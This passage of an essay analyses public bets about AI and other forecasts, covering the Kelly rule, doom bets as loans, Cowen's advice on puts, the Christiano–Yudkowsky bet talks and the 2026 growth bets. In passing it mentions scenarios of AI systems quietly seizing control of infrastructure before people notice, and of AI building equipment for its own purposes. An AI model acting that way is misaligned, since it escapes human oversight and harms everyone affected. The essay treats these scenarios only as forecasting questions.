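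Donating the winnings to charity makes bettors look less greedy. Marcus and Brundage say they pledged their stakes to charity because they want to contribute to public discussion, not to make money. Hanson doubts this works well, because he thinks a bet for charity still looks like bringing "profane money-lenders into a sacred temple". Silver's choice of the Red Cross as the recipient did not satisfy Sullivan. Giving the money to charity also doesn't protect the loser's reputation.

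Caplan's promise never to shame an opponent who loses is meant to reduce *L*. It would help if audiences adopted it too, but it binds only Caplan. One of his critics on Econlib complained that it also lets him bet without risk, since he can boast of his foresight when he wins and of his courage when he loses. The critic had a point, because a bet for a trivial sum can't deter anyone from exaggerating if nobody thinks less of the loser.

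Secrecy is the only change in the table that makes the original bet profitable. It removes *G*, *L* and *D*, leaving both people with an ordinary financial reason to be right. It may also make large bets easier to arrange. In August 2026, Scott Alexander revealed in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446* that he had won $250,000 in a bet related to the origins of COVID-19. Peter Miller, who was little known when he accepted a public $100,000 challenge on the same subject, also won about $250,000. Together they won about $500,000, which is more than both sides staked in all twelve agreed AI bets combined.

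Two years earlier, Alexander had published essays arguing that the virus had a natural origin. He then agreed to bet with one or more people who thought it had leaked from a laboratory. They bet on whether new evidence would lead superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, to favor the leak. In the latest poll, superforecasters still favored a natural origin at about the same rate.

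Alexander says he kept the details secret to avoid influencing the result. Superforecasters who knew about the bet might indeed have answered the poll differently. He says only that the losing side prefers to stay anonymous. They may want to protect their reputations, but they could equally want to avoid publicity about their wealth.

Nobody can have made a secret bet for the attention, which is its one advantage as evidence. But it becomes evidence only when somebody reveals it, and winners have more reason to reveal their bets than losers do. If ten people made secret bets on coin tosses and only the five winners spoke up, the public would see five bettors with perfect records.

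Even a full disclosure may reveal less about belief than it seems to. Alexander wrote that his bet about COVID-19 rested at least as much on a general rule as on the merits of his case. He thought that decisive evidence about a controversy rarely appears four to six years after the event, and that people rarely change their minds without it. Someone who was unsure where the virus came from could have taken his side for that reason alone.

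While the terms were secret, his readers couldn't use them to judge how firmly he believed in a natural origin. On the other side, one or more believers in a laboratory leak risked about half a million dollars, far more than most people ever stake on an opinion. Because they are still anonymous, the public can't credit them for their sincerity or trust them less for having lost.

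## How wealth, risk tolerance and the value of money after doom change a bet

The person who lost half a million dollars betting on the laboratory leak theory may have been very sure of it or just very rich. An extra dollar matters less to richer people, so the odds someone accepts depend on their wealth as well as their beliefs.

Economists often describe this with *logarithmic utility*, which means that each doubling of a person's wealth is equally valuable to them. Going from $50,000 to $100,000 is as good as going from $100,000 to $200,000, and losing half their money hurts as much as doubling it helps.

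Consider someone with this attitude who is 60% sure of a claim and can bet any fraction *f* of their wealth on it at even money. They will end up with either 1 + *f* or 1 − *f* times what they had, so they want to make this average as large as possible:

0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*)

It peaks where a slightly larger stake would add as much to the first term as it takes from the second, so 0.6/(1 + *f*) = 0.4/(1 − *f*). This gives *f* = 0.2, so they should stake 20% of their wealth. Staking more does them less good, and staking more than about 39% is worse than not betting. This is the *Kelly rule*, named after John Kelly of Bell Labs, who published it in 1956. If a bet pays *b* dollars for each dollar staked and the bettor believes the chance of winning is *p*, the best fraction to stake is *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*.

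The next table applies the same reasoning to an even-money bet of exactly $10,000.

| Bettor's wealth | Share of wealth at stake | Lowest belief at which the bet is worth taking | Best stake for someone who is 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | 83% | 75% | $2,400 |
| $20,000 | 50% | 63% | $4,000 |
| $50,000 | 20% | 55% | $10,000 |
| $1 million | 1% | 50.3% | $200,000 |

A person with $20,000 who is 60% sure should turn the bet down, while a millionaire who is barely more than 50% sure should take it. An audience that judged them by their answers would wrongly conclude that the millionaire was more confident. Wealth is also hard to define, because much of a young person's wealth is future salary, and some of a married person's money also belongs to their spouse, as Scott Sumner said of his own.

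The size of a stake is no better guide. Andrew Ho put up about $200,000 at 4:1 against explosive growth. Under the Kelly rule, someone who gave such growth a 5% chance should bet 75% of their wealth against it, so Ho's stake would suit a person with only about $267,000. Hardly anyone bets so aggressively, and with good reason, because the rule assumes that the bettor's probability is correct, and small doubts about it can greatly change the best stake. If the same person raised their estimate from 5% to 15% out of respect for the other side, the best stake would fall from 75% of their wealth to 25%.

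### A bet is one holding among many

The economist Noah Smith showed, with a pair of bets that together could not lose, that a bet may not reveal what the bettor believes. When US inflation was low, he bet the economist Brad DeLong that it would go over 5% by July 2015. DeLong gave him odds of 50:1, so Smith seemed to think the chance was above 2%. But Smith had also bet Patrick Chovanec that inflation would stay under 5%, and gave him odds of only 25:1. The stakes were pizza dinners. If inflation went over 5%, Smith would win 50 dinners and owe 25, and if it didn't, he would win one and lose one.

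Smith concluded in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) that a bet makes sense only when considered with everything else the bettor owns. Even without the second bet, his bet with DeLong could have been insurance against inflation eroding any cash he had in the bank. By the same logic, someone who owns AI shares can sensibly bet against AI while expecting it to succeed.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has wealth that is mostly shares the company won't yet let employees sell. The engineer will have $200,000 if AI booms by 2030 and $50,000 if it disappoints, and thinks the boom is 60% likely. A colleague offers an even-money bet of $10,000, and the engineer bets against the boom. The engineer expects to lose $2,000 on average. Under logarithmic utility the bet is still worth making, because it pays out when the engineer has only $50,000, and an extra dollar is then worth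 four times as much as it would be with $200,000. The ideal stake would be $50,000, which would leave the engineer with $150,000 after a boom and $100,000 after a disappointment.

A short formula covers this case and several that follow. Let *p* be a person's belief that something will happen, and let *k* be the value to them of an extra dollar if it happens, divided by the value of an extra dollar if it doesn't. A small bet on the event then breaks even for them at an implied probability *q*, where

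*q*/(1 − *q*) = *k* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

When *k* is 1, *q* equals *p*, and the odds a person will accept match their belief. For the engineer, *k* is ¼ and *p* is 60%, so *q* is about 27%. Someone who inferred the engineer's opinion of AI from the bet would think the engineer was a skeptic.

An engineer who could sell the shares would not need the bet, so the argument applies best to people who can't easily change what they own. Even they may find hedging awkward. In LessWrong's discussion of Smith's post, one reader recalled getting an unexpectedly good job, worrying that the company might go bankrupt, and considering a bet against its shares. The reader dropped the idea because the job involved disclosing such holdings. Another reader replied that most companies have explicit policies against such bets.

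People whose jobs AI threatens have the opposite reason to bet. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), a paper written mostly by AI agents under the direction of an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, models an abrupt advance in AI. Total consumption rises by half, but the owners of AI gain so much that an ordinary household's consumption falls by a quarter. Under the paper's assumptions, dividends from AI shares more than triple at that moment, and the household is risk-averse enough that an extra dollar becomes about 3.2 times as valuable to it. A household that thought the advance had a 10% chance would therefore bet as if the chance were 26%. So a translator who buys AI shares may be insuring against AI rather than supporting it.

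A bet can also insure against a non-financial loss. Smith imagined betting that Sarah Palin would become president, to partly compensate for his sadness if she did. A LessWrong reader gave the example of Stephen Hawking, who bet against the existence of black holes. Winning would be a small comfort if they didn't exist, and he would be too proud of his work on them to mind losing if they did.

Caplan replies to Smith that hardly anyone thinks this way. By Smith's own account, finance students need months to learn to look at the whole portfolio, and Caplan asks in Bet On It why anyone should expect ordinary people to do it without the course. He says people keep separate mental accounts. They may give inflation some thought when they choose investments, but they think hard about it when they bet on it, so the bet does reveal their view of inflation.

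Caplan is probably right about small bets. An engineer with $200,000 in shares who bets $50 on a benchmark is not managing risk. But his defense fails for bets large enough to matter, the only kind that critics of trivial stakes find convincing, because the more a loss would hurt, the more likely the bettor is to consider what else they own.

### When the same dollar is worth more in one world than another

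Wealth explains only part of *k*. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas 2022) describes a woman whose husband is paralyzed by a nerve disease. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. Because she would enjoy money more if she could spend it with him, she values a dollar more if he recovers, even if her bank balance is the same either way. If she values it twice as much, she will bet on his recovery at odds that imply an 18% chance. Someone who saw only her bets could not tell her from a woman who thought recovery 18% likely and valued money equally in both cases.

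Economists call this *state-dependent utility*, and it undermines the betting theory of belief that Ramsey and de Finetti began. The statistician Leonard Savage, who completed that theory in the 1950s, discussed a version of the example in letters with the economist Robert Aumann. Savage admitted that the problem was serious and wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along."

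A partial remedy is to make sure that the person has no other stake in the event. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999), a chapter that builds on work by Kadane and Robert Winkler in the 1980s, calls this the *no-stakes condition*. It compares three ways to measure an expert's belief. An experimenter can ask which lottery with known odds the expert finds as attractive as a prize that depends on the event, pay the expert according to the accuracy of a stated probability, or ask the expert to price a note that pays out if the event happens. The third method resembles an ordinary bet.

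If the expert values every dollar equally, all three methods give the right answer. If each extra dollar matters less than the last, the lottery still works under the no-stakes condition, but the other two methods become accurate only as the payments shrink toward zero. If the expert does have another stake in the event, all three can fail. This is a theoretical case for small bets, which Caplan's critics dismiss as meaningless. But making a bet on human extinction smaller can't satisfy the no-stakes condition, because everyone alive has a stake in whether it happens.

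Tsakas proposes a cleverer remedy, which is to ask the woman about something else. Her husband joins a drug trial with a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares whether he took the drug or the placebo, so she has no reason to distort her bets on which it was. Suppose she bets as if there is a 25% chance that he took the placebo if he recovers, and a 56.25% chance if he doesn't. Those figures average out to the 50% she was told only if she thinks his overall chance of recovery is 20%. The probability she had kept to herself, that he would recover on the placebo, must then be 0.25 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 10%.

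The method requires bets that pay out in each possible outcome, so it could work for a forecast about unemployment but not for extinction, which would leave nobody to collect. For a pessimist who expects to be dead, *k* is zero, and so *q* is zero. A person who thinks extinction 1% likely and one who thinks it 99% likely would both pay nothing for a ticket that pays out after extinction.

### Doom bets as loans

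Prepaid doom bets avoid this problem. Caplan sent Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms in Yudkowsky's words. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". He also wins if somebody in control of an AI deliberately uses it to end the world. That clause is worth nothing to him, and he remarked that he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect if it ended.

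If humanity survives, the bet amounts to a loan. Caplan described it as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", the after-inflation rate at which money doubles in 13 years. He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

A bank loan offers a pessimist the same advantage, because nobody repays a bank after extinction either. Someone who could borrow $100 at a real rate of 3% would owe $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and only if humanity survived, so they should prefer the loan to the bet. At 8% they would owe $272 and should prefer the bet. The choice depends on the interest rate they can get, whether they put the chance of doom at 1% or 99%. Savings also make the bet less useful, since a pessimist who wants to spend more before the end can start with their own money.

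The bet is informative only if the pessimist has no better source of cash. The table gives the terms of all three prepaid bets. Its last column assumes that the pessimist can't borrow elsewhere and considers $1 today as good as $1.05 in a year, after inflation, if they are alive to spend it.

| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if humanity survives, before inflation | Length | Real interest per year | Chance of doom at which the pessimist breaks even |
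|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Caplan, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% | 6% |
| Colbourn and Grilo, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 21% | 40% |
| Colbourn and Caplan, 2026 | $250 | $500 | Under 4 years | At least 19% | About 40% |

Yudkowsky's bet is therefore very weak evidence of what he believes. The terms double Caplan's money, but over so many years that someone who puts the chance of doom at 10% could take Yudkowsky's side. Yudkowsky also may not have meant the bet to measure his beliefs. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky made him announce that the bet was Yudkowsky's attempt to exploit this record to save the world.

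Greg Colbourn twice accepted much harsher terms, and the sum in 2024 was large enough to matter to most people. Caplan observed that he was getting a far better deal in 2026 than in 2017, even though people who expect doom should think his defeat had become more foreseeable. Colbourn said in 2024 that he saw about a 50% chance of never having to repay Vasco Grilo, above the 40% in the table. Grilo's own threshold was also 40%. He expected global stocks to turn his €10,000 into about €12,000 over the period, so the bet was worth it to him if he could expect at least 60% of the €20,000.

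It is less clear what Caplan and Grilo reveal by betting. They get paid only if humanity survives, but the money may not be worth much to them if AI has made everybody rich. Under logarithmic utility, $200 is worth half as much to a person whose wealth has doubled. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish make a similar point about whole economies. People who expect to be either dead or much richer have little reason to save, so real interest rates should be high if investors expect powerful AI soon, whether safe or not. Rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when they wrote, so they concluded that either such AI is decades away or markets are badly underestimating it. Someone who lends at 5.5% until 2030 is betting that AI will cause neither extinction nor an economic boom by then.

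### What the pessimist gains

Many readers of Grilo's announcement couldn't see why Colbourn had agreed. One argued that a person who receives €10,000 and intends to repay €20,000 must keep that €20,000 in reserve, which leaves them with €10,000 less to use before doom. Colbourn gave the money to PauseAI, and the reader thought he should have donated €10,000 from the reserve instead of betting. According to another reader, Yudkowsky had made much the same objection, although he had himself taken Colbourn's side of a bet in 2017.

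The objection would be decisive for someone who was certain of doom and had plenty of cash, but Colbourn thought he had about a 50% chance of living to need his savings. He planned to keep about half of his wealth for the long term, so he would have held a reserve even without the bet. Much of his money was also in a rental house, cryptocurrency and stakes in start-ups, which he couldn't quickly give away. He expected his investments to more than double in any future where humanity survived. The bet gave PauseAI cash in 2024, to be repaid from wealth that Colbourn might not have until 2028. It also left Grilo exposed if those investments failed, and securing repayment is a separate problem.

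Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, thought that Colbourn could have done strictly better by borrowing €10,000 and repaying about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% interest, but the rate could rise above 15%. Grilo advised pessimists to borrow from banks until the next loan would be as expensive as a bet, and then use both. On that view, a pessimist who refuses a bet at 21% may still have cheaper loans available.

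Colbourn's main reasons were different. He thought a donation to PauseAI in 2024 was worth much more than double the same donation in 2028, because it might help prevent the disaster, and he wanted to show how serious he was. He offered to bet up to $250,000. He said he would have preferred to bet against someone hostile to AI safety, since beating a sympathizer sends a weaker message.

Both reasons make sense, but they make the bet a weaker measure of his belief. A campaigner who gave doom only a 15% chance might pay 21% interest if they thought the next few years were decisive. One commenter objected that people who take financially bad bets to promote a cause shouldn't present them as plain statements of belief, and another thought the practice makes all bets harder to interpret. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money. He will owe a large sum if he is wrong, so he was not posturing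 for free.

Caplan remarked that sincere pessimists would be borrowing heavily, but how much more they should spend depends on how likely they think doom is. Suppose someone has $1 million to spend over the next 40 years and fears that AI will kill everyone at the end of the fourth year. With logarithmic utility and no interest, their spending each year should be proportional to their chance of being alive that year. If they are sure they will survive, they should spend $25,000 a year. A 10% chance of doom raises that to about $27,000 for each of the first four years, a 50% chance to about $45,000, and a 90% chance to about $132,000. Someone who puts the chance at 10% can therefore live almost normally without contradiction, but it is hard to understand why someone who puts it at 90% would save for retirement like everyone else, rather than spend the money on themselves or on preventing the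 disaster, as Colbourn did.

### Tyler Cowen's challenge

Cowen thinks bets mostly reveal personality and posturing, and in August 2026 he urged people who fear AI to invest accordingly instead. He was responding to the science writer Tom Chivers, who thought AI would most likely boost the economy enormously. In that case, betting on falling share prices would be foolish. Chivers also saw some risk that AI would kill everyone, which would make such a bet pointless.

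In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen advised continuing to own shares but spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on *out-of-the-money puts*. A put is a contract that lets its owner sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays off only in a crash. Cowen thinks most routes to catastrophe include a period of obvious trouble when the owner could cash in "well before everyone dies". He suspects that people who won't buy puts sense, deep down, that AI won't be so bad.

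Suppose a year's worth of puts costs $10,000 and would pay $200,000 in a crash. If the price reflects a 5% chance of an ordinary crash, someone who adds a 1% chance of a panic over AI expects to get back $12,000, and Cowen is right that they should buy. But sellers of insurance such as puts usually charge more than the expected payout. If the true chance of an ordinary crash is 3.5%, the same person expects to get back only $9,000. The decision depends on the yearly chance of a visible panic that sinks the market and leaves time to spend the winnings, and someone who thinks doom is 50% likely could still put that chance at 1%.

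Some of Cowen's critics think there would be no such panic, because AI systems would control all infrastructure before any humans began to worry. Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) that the critics making this argument are humans who are already worried. If the evidence convinced them, he asked, why would more of it, such as a series of cyberattacks, not convince investors? And if the end will be too sudden and stealthy for anyone to notice, how can they see it coming now? He added that people who buy puts out of savings and then die suddenly did not have to lower their standard of living before death.

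His question about evidence is a good one for anybody who is certain of a silent takeover, but less of a problem for someone who merely thinks it possible. Investors could also become frightened of AI while AI companies' profits kept share prices high. The point about dying suddenly shows only that puts would do no harm in that case. Buyers lose the money they spent on puts if humanity survives and the market doesn't crash, which is when that money would be useful.

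The political commentator Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, reported that people worried about AI safety had given him plenty of investment advice, most of it to bet on AI. He profited from following their suggestion to buy Nvidia, and would also have profited if he had followed their suggestion to get a job at Anthropic and be paid partly in stock. These people believe that AI will become transformative and that this might lead to extinction. Investors can act only on the belief that AI will become transformative, and the opposing view is that AI is a bubble.

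Cowen had tried to rule this answer out. He considers long positions, meaning investments that gain when prices rise, to be "easy bets" because they earn normal returns even if the investor's theory is wrong. That is true of an index fund, but Yglesias knows prominent worriers who recommend out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which expire worthless unless the market rises sharply. A portfolio full of AI shares can also lose heavily. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, lost $35 billion within two weeks in July 2026, as Cowen noted in the Free Press.

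People who made these trades risked money on their claims about AI's power but not on their claims about its danger. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that the worriers' position is so hard to tell apart from optimism. Their investments can't show which view they hold, because Nvidia shares would be worthless after extinction whether the investor had put its chance at 5% or 85%.

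## Why the two sides struggle to agree on terms

Investors can bet only on what markets price. Two people making a private bet can choose any question, but they have to find one on which they disagree and word it so that both will accept the answer. In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to do this in a series of long exchanges. Although they knew each other's arguments well and both took the danger from AI seriously, they agreed on only one clear bet.

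Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Christiano expected many companies to make many small improvements, and the world economy to speed up visibly before the most dangerous systems appeared. Yudkowsky thought AI might have only modest economic effects until somebody found the right idea, and that the end could then come quickly. He compared this to the Wright brothers' airplane, which flew when earlier machines hadn't. According to Ajeya Cotra, another researcher in the discussion, Christiano thought AI's equivalent of that flight had already happened and, like the original, had not been a huge deal at first.

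### Theories that agree until late

In one transcribed session, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed why a bet was so hard to find. Cotra pointed out that Christiano had offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky replied that they also needed an actual disagreement. Each man thought his own theory fitted the present world, so each would forecast the next few years by extending the trends he could see. Yudkowsky imagined pointing to a trend and hearing Christiano offer to bet that it would continue. He would protest, "No that is MY trend", and they would fail to bet.

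Suppose both sides give a 90% chance that a certain benchmark score will stay on trend next year, but one gives a 70% chance, and the other 10%, that the world economy will double within four years before AI causes a catastrophe. Because they agree about the benchmark, no odds on it can attract them both. They could bet on the doubling, but they might learn the result too late for it to be useful.

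Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that economists and AI insiders remain far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground, and suggests that they differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI. If so, they could agree about everything AI has done so far and still have no short-term bet to make.

Cotra proposed that the two men get around this by betting on whether more than a certain number of performance measures in a set would break above their trends within two or three years. Small disagreements can add up in such a bet. If one person gives each of ten independent trends a 10% chance of breaking and another gives each a 25% chance, the first puts the chance of at least three breaks at 7% and the second at 47%.

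Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted that they could settle the terms, starting with what would count as a break. He also expected AI developers to aim at whatever benchmarks people were watching, so that scores would stay on trend while becoming less connected to the abilities they were supposed to measure. He thought people's sense of how intelligent a system is would be harder to fool, but also "much harder to measure and bet upon".

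Christiano and Yudkowsky each thought the other should commit himself further. Christiano said he had made his open offer to bet largely out of frustration, because Yudkowsky kept saying that people like Christiano get surprised by reality. If Yudkowsky thought this style of reasoning failed in practice, Christiano said, "you ought to be willing to bet about something". He accepted that they might agree about everything observable and differ only about AGI, but said that Yudkowsky then couldn't claim that the evidence was on his side.

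Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano were trying to bet too early. He wanted them to describe the final days before powerful AI and work backward to earlier signs. He had already named two events that would count in Christiano's favor: a $10 trillion training run, and fairly good programmers ordinarily earning $20 million a year. He thought Christiano was slightly obliged to reciprocate and should be able to name events that would make him worry that Yudkowsky was right.

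But as Yudkowsky admitted, Christiano's theory didn't require either event to happen soon. Without a deadline, the events could prove Christiano right but never wrong. A deadline decades away would have fixed this in principle, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world would last that long.

Christiano had the better argument on one point. Someone who claims that events keep surprising a rival is implying something about the next few years, and should be able to find one surprise to bet on. Yudkowsky's claim about how the world ends doesn't imply anything about those years, and he could have kept it while dropping the claim about surprises.

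### Growth "driven by AI"

The two men came closest to a bet on their real disagreement when Yudkowsky brought up the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He thought AI might well prove it before having much effect on the economy. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before the world economy grew by a sustained 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance at over 90%. If that guess was right, a bet at odds implying a 62% chance would have given each man, by his own estimate, an expected gain of about $28 for every $100 in the pot.

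Yudkowsky wouldn't go that high. He was mainly confident that such growth would not happen before the world ended, and he wasn't sure that a proof had even a 50% chance of coming before then. The bet would therefore have needed a rule for the case where the world ended with neither a proof nor fast growth, even though nobody could collect in that case.

The 7% threshold also worried Yudkowsky, because growth might reach it for reasons unrelated to AI if the world lasted long enough. Before betting at even 80%, he wanted a good forecaster to estimate when that might happen. Christiano had limited the bet to growth "driven by AI", but Yudkowsky thought that condition sounded "very hard to evaluate". A new technology, cheap energy or recovery from a war could raise output in the same years as AI, and no statistical office publishes AI's share of growth.

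They then tried to bet on sudden technical advances instead. Christiano said he would be surprised if a clever new idea helped more than quadrupling spending on computing power, and Yudkowsky expected bigger gains than that. To test the wording, Yudkowsky imagined that Google DeepMind released a translation program in 2023 that was nearly as good as a human. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's existing translator would be by then, and whether the market for the new one would be large compared with its research costs.

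Yudkowsky then added an imaginary graph showing the program matching the previous best system with one-twelfth of the computing power. He noted that a nitpicker could object that the comparison was a year out of date and that the new program also used another recent technique. Christiano would have accepted a less exact test that other developers were also trying to pass. Yudkowsky replied that such a test wouldn't show whether DeepMind had simply used more computing power, and that companies were unlikely to publish the data for their expensive models.

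"A big jump" was thus almost as hard to define as AGI. Christiano predicted that no score people were already tracking would jump, that Yudkowsky would point to some new application instead, and that he himself would answer that it wasn't very valuable.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The one clear bet came from another exchange, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best young mathematicians. Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would be able to win gold by the end of 2025 at 16% or more. Christiano at first thought gold was well over five years away. He later put the chance at 4%, then raised it to 8% after looking at past problems and medal thresholds.

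In February 2022 Christiano published both forecasts, his own at under 8% and Yudkowsky's at over 16%. He also gave AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and invited Yudkowsky to bet on that as well.

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked credibility instead of money. Christiano proposed that if an AI won a gold medal, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit. An observer who had trusted both men equally would then favor Yudkowsky 2:1 (his 16% divided by Christiano's 8%). If no AI won gold, the observer would favor Christiano by only about 1.1:1 (92% divided by 84%). Christiano was uneasy about having the more extreme forecast. He had wanted Yudkowsky to make a surprising prediction, but they couldn't find any clean disagreement "that would resolve before the end of days".

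A bet on the Olympiad was much easier to word than one on growth driven by AI, but Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed much less about it. At odds implying a 12% chance, each could have expected to gain only $4 for every $100 in the pot. If Christiano had guessed Yudkowsky's figure correctly, that is one-seventh of the expected gain from a bet on the Riemann hypothesis.

Even a bet on whether an AI would win a gold medal needed detailed terms. Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted a long clarification on Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI had to keep to the contestants' time limits and would get no partial credit. If its operators translated a problem into formal logic, the translation could not make the problem easier for a human. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report only the one that won gold, but it could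 split its computing power among a hundred approaches during a single attempt. Christiano doubted that most of these cases would come up.

Christiano could not resolve one ambiguity alone. Yudkowsky had spoken of a capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest in July. A system built in October that solved the July problems would count only under Yudkowsky's version. Christiano said he would have given that version about a 10% chance, and asked Yudkowsky how he would judge it. On the same market, one trader argued that a new model's gold-level score on the 2024 problems should count, but Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest mattered.

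In July 2025 models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six Olympiad problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Olympiad officials had graded Google's answers. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. But neither model solved the sixth and hardest problem, so Christiano's other forecast held up. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) notes that the result was therefore not entirely clear-cut.

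One reader said that by the time the result came in, they had lost track of the theories behind the disagreement. Christiano had warned in 2022 that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It had little to do with whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete, since few companies had invested in proving theorems.

People who care less about the deeper dispute can agree on such a bet with less effort. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a cash bet between its author and Michael Vassar on the same feat. The two bettors borrowed the conditions of an existing question on the forecasting site Metaculus, dropped its requirement that the AI be open-source, and named someone to decide the result if they couldn't agree on it.

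### A growth bet in two days

On August 14, 2026, Benjamin Moll posted on X proposing a bet on explosive economic growth, and William MacAskill suggested terms the same day. By the end of the next day they had agreed on the odds and main clauses. They could work this fast because both accepted one official statistic, real GDP per person, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes every quarter.

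They also avoided the problem that had troubled Yudkowsky. Despite its title, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* doesn't require AI to be the cause of the growth. Growth of 15% would be so extraordinary that the bettors evidently saw no need to prove what had caused it. A bet on 3% growth would have needed a clause about causes, because the US economy has often grown that fast without AI.

*Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on Bet On It, describes an earlier bet that also measured growth from a previous peak. Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders that world output would exceed its previous yearly peak by 30% in some year before 2043. Barnett also wins if world energy consumption does the same, which would help him if AI's output didn't appear in GDP.

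The table shows how each of the main clauses in the 2026 bet would work, using invented figures.

| Clause | What it prevents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Growth counts only from the highest level reached by a year earlier | A rebound from a recession wins the bet | Output per person falls 12%, then rises 16%. It is only 2% above its old peak. |
| The population includes only humans | A change in official definitions hides real growth | Output rises 20%, but statisticians add AI systems equal to 10% of the population. Official growth per "person" is 9%. |
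| Later revisions don't reopen a settled bet | The loser asks for the money back years later | The BEA reports 16% growth in 2030 and lowers it to 14% in 2032. The fast-growth side keeps its winnings. |
| Results between 14.5% and 15.5% depend on the BEA's third estimate | A rough early figure decides a close result | The first estimate is 15.1% and the third is 14.8%. The fast-growth side has not won. |
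| Payments rise with consumer prices | Inflation shrinks the stakes | At 3% inflation, a fixed $60,000 would lose about a fifth of its value by early 2034. |
| An arbiter decides disputed or ambiguous results | The bet has no answer | The BEA stops publishing the series in 2031. |

Moll, who is betting against fast growth, posted the clause about recessions, and MacAskill, who is betting on fast growth, posted the clause about humans. Each closed a loophole that could have made him lose the bet, which is one advantage of having opponents write the terms together. The five bettors also divided the wager into three separate bets: MacAskill against Moll, Samuel Albanie against Andrew Ho, and Tom Cohen against Ho. So nobody has to pay for a partner who defaults, although all five still depend on their own opponents to pay.

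One gap in the terms is that revisions can help the fast-growth side more than they can hurt it, because that side wins as soon as *any* BEA release shows a qualifying quarter. Read literally, a quarter first reported at 13% could win the bet if the BEA raised it to 16% two years later. But if the BEA first reported 16% and then cut the figure to 13%, the fast-growth side would already have won.

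A disaster could also win the bet for the fast-growth side. If a pandemic killed a fifth of Americans and output fell by only 8%, output *per person* would rise by 15%. Nobody would call that explosive growth, but it would satisfy the bet's wording. This is far-fetched, and five people who trust each other would probably resolve the dispute. But even a precise measure is only reliable while the rest of the world stays roughly normal.

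Leaving the choice of arbiter until later was riskier. In August 2026 neither side knew who would need a sympathetic ruling, so they could have agreed on a fair-minded economist quite easily. If the BEA dropped the series just after reporting growth of 14%, each side would have a good idea of how candidates would rule and could veto the ones it disliked. The terms don't say what happens if they can't agree on anyone.

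### Leaving it to a judge

Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky took about a month to agree on their bet, partly because they wanted it to cover much more. Caplan writes that Karnofsky was trying to capture the idea that "Stuff is going to get extremely crazy (due to AI)". Because Karnofsky hadn't decided whether the craziness would be good or bad, he wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. Output would have to grow by an average of 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years, while at 3% a year it would less than double.

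World output has to pass one of these limits "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky was thinking of AI systems that build huge amounts of equipment in outer space for their own purposes, or for no clear purpose. Official statistics might omit this equipment because no human makes, buys or uses it. Caplan has promised to count it. The clause avoids a weakness of the BEA's series, but nobody publishes figures for such output, so somebody has to estimate it.

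Caplan will judge his own bet. The wording gives Karnofsky some protection, because he wins if Caplan finds it merely *plausible* that output passed one of the limits. If Caplan honestly estimated in 2040 that output was between 3.5 and 4.5 times the 2024 level, he ought to pay. If the bet were settled by an official series, a result of 3.99 times, which one reader joked about, would be a narrow win for Caplan. Under the plausibility rule, Karnofsky should probably win. The terms give Karnofsky no way to appeal if Caplan disagrees.

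A deadline so distant also requires rules for death and illness. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated before then, the loser owes nothing, but one of three backup judges Caplan has named will still declare a winner. Cancelling the payment makes the bet weaker as a wager on disaster. If a catastrophe halved world output by killing half of humanity at random, the chance that both men survived and the loser had to pay would be only one in four.

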